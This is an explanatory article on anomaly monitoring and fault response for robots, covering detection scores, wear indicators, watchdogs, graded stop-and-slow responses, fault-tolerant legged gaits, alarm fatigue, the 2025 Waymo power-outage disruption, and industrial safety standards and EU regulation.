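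The failure seems to be much rarer outside images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested likelihood scores on 47 tabular datasets and found an average AUROC of 0.86, the highest of 14 methods. Their definition of the failure is fairly narrow because it requires most other methods to do clearly better. It therefore excludes one dataset with an AUROC below 0.5, on which many of the other methods also failed. They attribute the difference from images to the number of values and the correlations between them. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, and neighbouring pixels are more strongly correlated than columns usually are.

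A robot's readings at one moment are more like a row in such a table. A window of 100 successive readings from 20 channels is more like an image because it has 2,000 closely related values, so the risk is probably higher with windows. *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space* (Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga, 2026) reports a failure of this kind in artificial signals. The likelihood score detected a change in frequency but missed two changes in amplitude, while a test of whether the model's internal values still had the right distribution detected all three. But on a large benchmark of mostly real recordings, the likelihood score did better than the distribution test, 0.41 to 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper also reports that flat signals remain difficult, so a likelihood monitor still needs the separate check for stuck sensors.

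### Averages that dilute a fault

An average over many channels can hide a fault in one of them, which is why RAPT also scores the worst channel. Averaging over time can hide short faults in the same way. Suppose the anomaly score is normally 1 and a slipping gear raises it to 10 for 0.2 seconds. The average over one second rises to 2.8, but the average over ten seconds rises only to 1.18. With a threshold of 2, the monitor would detect the slip using the one-second average but miss it using the ten-second average.

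Baumgartner and colleagues measured this effect with windows of different lengths. Their score combines precision and detection rate over all thresholds, and 100 is perfect. The score was 79.9 for windows of 20 steps and 82.1 for 64 steps. It fell to 58.3 at 200 steps, where the longer window diluted the anomalies, but rose to 78.3 at 400, so it does not change steadily with length. These figures come from a single artificial signal.

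Noise affects short windows more than long ones, and small lasting faults don't stand out in a short window. The monitor can use a short and a long window side by side, each with its own threshold. Engineers should calibrate the two thresholds together, since either can cause a false alarm.

### Early signs of wear

Wear can go undetected for months. A moving baseline may shift along with it, and a fixed model may be too coarse to detect it. Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud (2026) argue in *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* that reconstruction models smooth out the early signs of wear. The torque of a factory robot's joint jumps between distinct levels as the robot waits, moves quickly or holds a load. Models that minimise the average squared error tend to produce values between these levels.

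For example, suppose a current switches unpredictably between 1 A and 7 A, spending half the time at each. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 4 A, so the error is always 3 A. If wear raises the upper level to 7.5 A, the average error grows by only 8%. If wear raises the lower level to 1.5 A instead, the average error falls, so the worn robot looks healthier than before.

Their alternative records which combinations of readings occur and does not try to reconstruct them:

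1. Take three successive torque readings from one joint and treat them as a point in three-dimensional space.
2. Divide the space into a grid with 100 steps along each axis.
3. Mark every cell that the joint visits during a healthy period.
4. In later operation, calculate the share of the latest 5,000 points that fall in unmarked cells. This share is the joint's health indicator.

In the example, 7.5 A falls in a new cell even though it is close to the old level. Each joint has its own indicator, so technicians know which joint to check when one rises. At the study's five readings a second, 5,000 points take about 17 minutes to collect, which is fast enough to detect wear but far too slow to detect a collision.

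The researchers tested the method on 21 robots from a car manufacturer's fleet, five of which had failed, using up to three years of data. The score in the table averages several properties of a good health indicator, such as rising steadily before a failure. For the real robots, it also includes how consistent the final values were and how well they stood out from healthy variation, so the two columns are not directly comparable. The simulation had five normal levels, some of which shifted gradually, and a controller that compensated for the shift.

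| Method | Real robots | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.70 | 0.990 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.66 | 0.989 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.63 | 0.991 |
| Distance from the average point | 0.60 | 0.985 |
| Variational autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.60 | 0.787 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.57 | 0.786 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.46 | 0.978 |

The results support the grid more clearly than the explanation. The plain autoencoder was the worst of these methods on the real robots but did almost as well as the grid in simulation, where smoothing should also have hurt it. A much longer stretch of data and a wider middle layer raised its score on the real robots from 0.46 to 0.58, still below the grid's.

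With only five failures, the gap between 0.70 and 0.66 could easily be chance, and Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues describe the scores that depend on comparing failed robots as indicative. The study doesn't report detection rates or false alarm rates at a threshold, so it can't show how much warning a technician would get. The grid treats each joint separately, so it would miss two joints whose readings are each normal but inconsistent with each other. It also becomes obsolete when somebody reprograms the robot.

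### Monitors that fail together with the robot

Sensors that share a component can fail together, so Khalastchi and colleagues compare a suspicious sensor only with sensors that share no component with it. In a small aircraft, for example, their method would not check the altimeter against the airspeed indicator, because both rely on the static system for outside air pressure.

The monitor can also share parts with the robot it checks, and a shared clock is easy to overlook. If the robot's clock runs 10% fast, the controller moves every joint 10% too fast, but the software calculates speeds with the same clock and gets the expected values. An accelerometer would reveal the error, because accelerations grow by 21%.

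Many monitors run a check only when new readings arrive. If the program that delivers the readings crashes, the checks stop and no alarm is raised, just as in normal operation. A power cut or an overloaded processor can have the same effect. Suppose a quarter of all faults also stop the monitor, and it detects 90% of the rest. Its overall detection rate is then about 68%, and a better anomaly score could raise it to 75% at most.

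A watchdog timer can detect some faults that the monitor cannot. This simple circuit, ideally with its own clock and power supply, triggers a stop unless it receives a signal from the monitor at regular intervals. The monitor should send the signal only after it has checked fresh readings, because a program can keep running on old data. The watchdog does not check whether the readings are correct, so the monitor still needs at least one sensor that the fault does not affect. These remedies all address accidental faults, and a monitor calibrated on such faults is not guaranteed to detect changes deliberately chosen to look normal.

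## What the alarm should make the robot do

When readings from the worn shoulder joint trigger an alarm, the arm could stop at once, finish the lift slowly, or carry on and log the fault for the technician. The right choice depends on how soon the fault could hurt someone and whether the robot can safely stand still.

| Response | Works when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm and carry on | The anomaly is small and changes slowly | The fault can get worse within seconds |
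| Slow down | Less speed means less force and more time | The robot needs its speed to stay up or to keep pace with traffic |
| Retry the action | The first attempt failed by chance | A part has jammed, and each attempt bends it further |
| Switch to another sensor or controller | The diagnosis is right and the spare works | The rejected sensor was right, as on the Moon lander |
| Ask a person | The robot can wait safely | The answer comes too late |
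| Stop and hold position | The robot is stable when it stands still | The robot is in mid-step, in traffic or pressing on someone |
| Cut the power | The motors themselves are the danger | The arm or its load can drop |

### When stopping is dangerous

An arm bolted to the floor is the easy case because it can stay still for hours once its brakes lock. But cutting the power leaves only the brakes to hold the arm up, so an arm with a worn brake would drop its load. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's law on machinery safety, lists falling parts among the hazards that a power failure must not cause. Stopping can also trap someone, for example by keeping a worker's hand pressed against a table, so the regulation lets an emergency stop trigger a protective movement where necessary.

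A humanoid in mid-step stays upright only because its other foot lands in time. Suppose its centre of mass is at a height $h$ of 0.7 m and is $x_0 = 5$ cm beyond the edge of the supporting foot when all the joints lock. The robot tips over like a falling pole, and the overhang grows roughly as

$$x(t) = x_0 \cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right).$$

That gives 17 cm after half a second and more than a metre after one second, by which time the robot is on the floor. *Standing Tall* (2025) describes a fall predictor that had an average response time of 0.44 seconds and gave its warning 1.52 seconds before the fall. That is enough time for a robot to take a step or crouch, but not to consult a person. Those figures come from disturbances similar to those in the training data, for which the predictor raised no false alarms. On a wider range of pushes, its false alarm rate was 13% for pushes to the robot's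 side.

A drone that cuts its motors at a height of 10 m hits the ground 1.4 seconds later at 14 m/s. A car that stops in its lane on a motorway is stable, but a driver approaching from behind at 100 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 42 m before braking. Pulling over is usually better, although in the Cruise accident the car dragged the pedestrian while pulling over.

The safe response for these machines is a manoeuvre, such as kneeling, landing or pulling over, so engineers have to make sure that enough of the robot still works after a fault to carry it out.

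### A graded response

A robot arm can respond in steps. Take the shoulder's anomaly score again, with 50 checks a second:

1. If the score exceeds 5, the arm slows to a quarter of its normal speed and the software saves the recent readings.
2. If the score exceeds 7, the arm stops and its brakes lock.
3. After a slowdown, the arm returns to full speed once the score has stayed below 3 for two seconds. A third slowdown within an hour leads to a stop.
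4. After a stop, the alarm stays on until a person resets it, even if the score drops.
5. The reset does not move the arm. Restarting takes a separate command, which the software accepts only if nobody is within reach and the score stays normal during a slow test movement.

If residuals are independent and Gaussian, a healthy joint exceeds 5 about once in ten hours and almost never exceeds 7. Heavier tails would make both more frequent. A false slowdown loses less than two seconds of work, while a false stop loses several minutes if a technician has to come. By the cost formula for thresholds, the slowdown should therefore have the lower threshold.

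The third step uses a lower limit for ending a slowdown than for starting one. With a single limit of 5, a score hovering around 5 would make the arm repeatedly slow down and speed up. Slowing down can also remove the symptom. A loose bearing that rattles only at full speed goes quiet when the arm slows, so the arm speeds up and the rattle returns. The robot can detect this cycle by counting slowdowns.

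If an alarm makes the robot slow down, the monitor also needs training data from normal slow movement. Hornung and colleagues' detector flagged many readings from a healthy arm that moved faster than in training, and unusually slow movement could cause the same problem. The slowdown would then raise the anomaly score and trigger an unnecessary stop.

Latching the alarm, as in the fourth step, matters most with self-updating thresholds. The European Union's regulation requires latching for emergency stop devices. The stop command must stay in force until somebody deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must only allow a restart, not trigger one. After other stops, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. Automatic restart could suit an arm behind a fence, but would hardly be suitable for one beside a worker.

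Retries need a limit. If a healthy gripper misses one in ten cans by chance, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing three in a row, so a third straight miss is good evidence of a lasting fault.

### From the fault to a standstill

Suppose an arm hands parts to a worker, and a faulty drive pushes its hand off course. The hand keeps its speed until the brakes act, and the monitor stops the arm after three exceedances in a row. These invented figures give the time and the distance the hand travels:

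| Stage | Time at 1 m/s | Distance | Time at 0.25 m/s | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual grows past the threshold | 60 ms | 60 mm | 60 ms | 15 mm |
| Wait for the next check, at worst | 20 ms | 20 mm | 20 ms | 5 mm |
| Two more checks | 40 ms | 40 mm | 40 ms | 10 mm |
| Computing | 2 ms | 2 mm | 2 ms | 1 mm |
| Signal reaches the drives | 8 ms | 8 mm | 8 ms | 2 mm |
| Braking at 5 m/s² | 200 ms | 100 mm | 50 ms | 6 mm |
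| **Total** | **330 ms** | **230 mm** | **180 ms** | **39 mm** |

The worker may be moving too. If $t$ is the time before braking starts, $v_r$ and $v_w$ are the speeds of the robot and the worker, and $a$ is the deceleration, the two need a gap of at least

$$d = (v_r + v_w)\,t + \frac{v_r^2}{2a} + v_w\frac{v_r}{a}.$$

For a worker walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the gap is 76 cm at full speed and 33 cm at quarter speed. If a fault develops gradually, the low threshold may slow the arm before the high one stops it.

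A faster computer would save almost no time, because computing takes only 2 of the 330 milliseconds. The detection delay matters much more. Huang and colleagues' surgical monitor took 0.98 seconds on average to detect a failure. With that delay, this arm would need a gap of 3 m, so the monitor could not protect anyone standing within the arm's reach. It could still prevent damage to the parts and the gripper.

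### Walking on with a damaged leg

A robot far from any technician may do better to adapt to the damage and keep going. *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* describes the fault-detection half of such a system. A separate autoencoder monitors each leg, and the team plans to have the controller pick a gait for the other three legs when one autoencoder detects damage. The team designed those gaits earlier, assuming the damaged leg was already known.

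The data came from 170 runs, each over one or two metres. The robot was intact in 70 runs, and each of its four legs was damaged in 15 to 31 runs. The method still needed the damaged runs to set its thresholds. The paper gives results for the two front legs only. The detector ran on saved recordings and gave an answer in under two minutes, which is much too slow for a robot that is losing its balance. Linking the detector to the gaits is future work.

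The controller also must identify which leg is damaged. Losing the left front leg changes the load on the others, so their autoencoders might raise alarms too. The results do not show how often that happens.

A second system does link diagnosis to movement. In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) used labelled faults in simulated robots to train a classifier that recognises four conditions from recent readings: no fault, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg, and two failed hind legs. Each condition has its own small control network, and the classifier's output determines which one runs. Training used more than 16,000 simulated robots at once, about 4,000 for each condition. When the researchers switched off both hind legs on a real Unitree Go2, the robot dragged itself across flat ground with its front legs. With only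 the left hind leg off, it crossed rocky terrain on three legs.

The modular controller earned higher rewards in simulation than a single network trained for all four conditions, and its lead was largest with two failed legs. The paper does not report how often the classifier is right, but a false diagnosis of two failed legs could make a healthy robot drag its body along the ground. The controller has no suitable network for a fault outside the list, and adding faults to the list requires more simulation.

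*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) describes a 68 kg robot that adapts to faults without a separate diagnosis step. Its single control network receives the three latest sets of readings, taken 20 milliseconds apart, and learned in simulation to keep the robot walking after a random motor lost power. The robot often switched to three legs after a knee fault, but after a hip fault it usually kept using the damaged leg, which could still help with balance. Giving the network two sets of readings instead of one made the largest difference, and further sets added little. The real robot kept walking after a rear knee lost power, but the researchers tested it only on flat ground.

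This network compensates without raising an alarm, so the fault could go unnoticed until a second motor fails. A separate monitor should still record it. Some gait repairs also require knowing more than which leg is damaged. The method in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) reliably identified the damaged legs when there were two, but struggled to tell how many segments were missing.

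### Operators who stop believing the alarm

An alarm that alerts a person helps only if that person takes it seriously. If one run in 1,000 is anomalous, about one alarm in 76 would be real at RAPT's measured rates. If each check takes five minutes, the operator would spend more than six hours on checks for every real anomaly.

People tend to ignore alarms that are usually false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. It is hard to say how strong this effect is among robot operators, because researchers have studied it less than the machinery. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, and fewer on social questions such as users' trust.

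The effect could easily outweigh the benefit of a sensitive monitor. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of faults, but its operator has lost patience and checks only half the alarms. Together they catch 47.5% of faults. If a less sensitive monitor detects 80% of faults and its operator checks 95% of the alarms, they catch 76%. An engineer who sets the alarm threshold by weighing missed faults against false alarms should therefore use the combined detection rate of monitor and operator. A robot that slows down automatically when an alarm goes off avoids the problem, because no operator has to respond.

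### One power cut, many robots

Independent false alarms are easy to plan for. If each of 1,000 robots raises one every 1,000 hours on average, remote staff get about one an hour. But an outside event can trigger alarms on all the robots at once, and the average is useless for planning for that.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights, some in the middle of intersections, Fortune (2025) reported. Their sensors were not at fault, since the lights really were off. But any fleet whose monitors respond to an anomaly by asking a person could stop in the same way.

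Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the requests came in faster than the company could answer them, and the delays added to the congestion. The account does not give the number of taxis that got stuck.

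A queue like this forms suddenly. Suppose 20 people can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. On an ordinary day they get 10 a minute and nobody waits. If a power cut raises that to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 taxis are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front. The queue stops growing only when so many taxis are standing still that few are left to send new requests. Halving the requests to 30 a minute would prevent the queue.

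Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it began sending the taxis information about regional outages so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This is a sensible use of evidence from outside the vehicle, but wrong information could mislead the whole fleet at once.

Stopped robots can also get in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, pointed out that some of the taxis blocked others, so clearing the street could require moving particular taxis first. That is difficult for a company that handles each taxi separately. During the outage, Waymo eventually acted on the whole fleet by pausing the service, telling the taxis to park and bringing them back in waves.

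Waiting can also become unsafe if it lasts too long. In July 2026, idling Waymo taxis ran out of battery in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). On 18 November, Waymo paused its service after several taxis got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The following week, it paused service before a storm arrived because of the forecast (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*).

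### What safety rules require

Safety standards for factory robots are built around safety functions, such as limiting an arm's speed or stopping it when someone opens a gate. ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of these functions from performance level a to level e. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, generally required level d and a design in which no single fault disables the function. The 2025 edition largely replaces this blanket rule with a level for each function, as the compliance firm IBF Solutions explains. It also calls for more than 20 safety functions, compared with a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

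One way to meet the new minimum is to show that the function has fewer than $4.43 \times 10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour, a figure listed in KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*. That is about one in 257 years of continuous operation. RAPT missed 7 of 63 anomalous runs. If a dangerous anomaly occurred once in 1,000 hours, a monitor with that miss rate would miss one every 9,000 hours, about 250 times the limit. The comparison is rough because the limit mainly concerns hardware failures, not anomalies missed by a working detector.

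Testing alone could hardly close the gap, because showing with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous failures is below the limit takes about 6.8 million hours without one. Engineers certify ordinary safety functions by adding up the known failure rates of relays, sensors and processors, and building in duplicates and self-tests. Nobody has a comparable table for the mistakes of a neural network.

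The European Union's machinery regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, deals with learning more directly. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in a risk assessment, and the machine must not change its settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while learning. A safety function could therefore hardly rely on a self-updating threshold that can adapt to a slow fault. Safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning need a stricter assessment, and records of the software's safety-related decisions must be kept for a year. The regulation's definitions do not cover "self-evolving", so it is less clear whether the term includes a network that stops learning before deployment. Road vehicles fall under other laws.

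The EU's AI Act would have applied its rules for high-risk systems to machinery, but an amendment published in July 2026 moved these requirements to the machinery regulation, as KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write the more detailed requirements. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue on behalf of trade unions that workers will lack AI-specific legal protection until then. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot replace a legal duty.

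Engineers usually keep a certified safety function and add a learned monitor to it. The certified function might limit the arm to 0.25 m/s whenever a worker is near and cut the power if the arm goes faster. The learned monitor may slow the arm further or stop it earlier, but it can't raise the limit or cancel a stop. If the monitor misses a fault, the certified function still protects the worker, and if it raises a false alarm, the factory loses a little time.

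This arrangement works for an arm because slowing down and stopping are almost always safe. On a humanoid, an unnecessary stop in mid-step could injure someone, so a false alarm from the learned monitor is a safety problem too. The monitor should be able to request only manoeuvres that the robot can complete from its current position, such as finishing the step and standing still.
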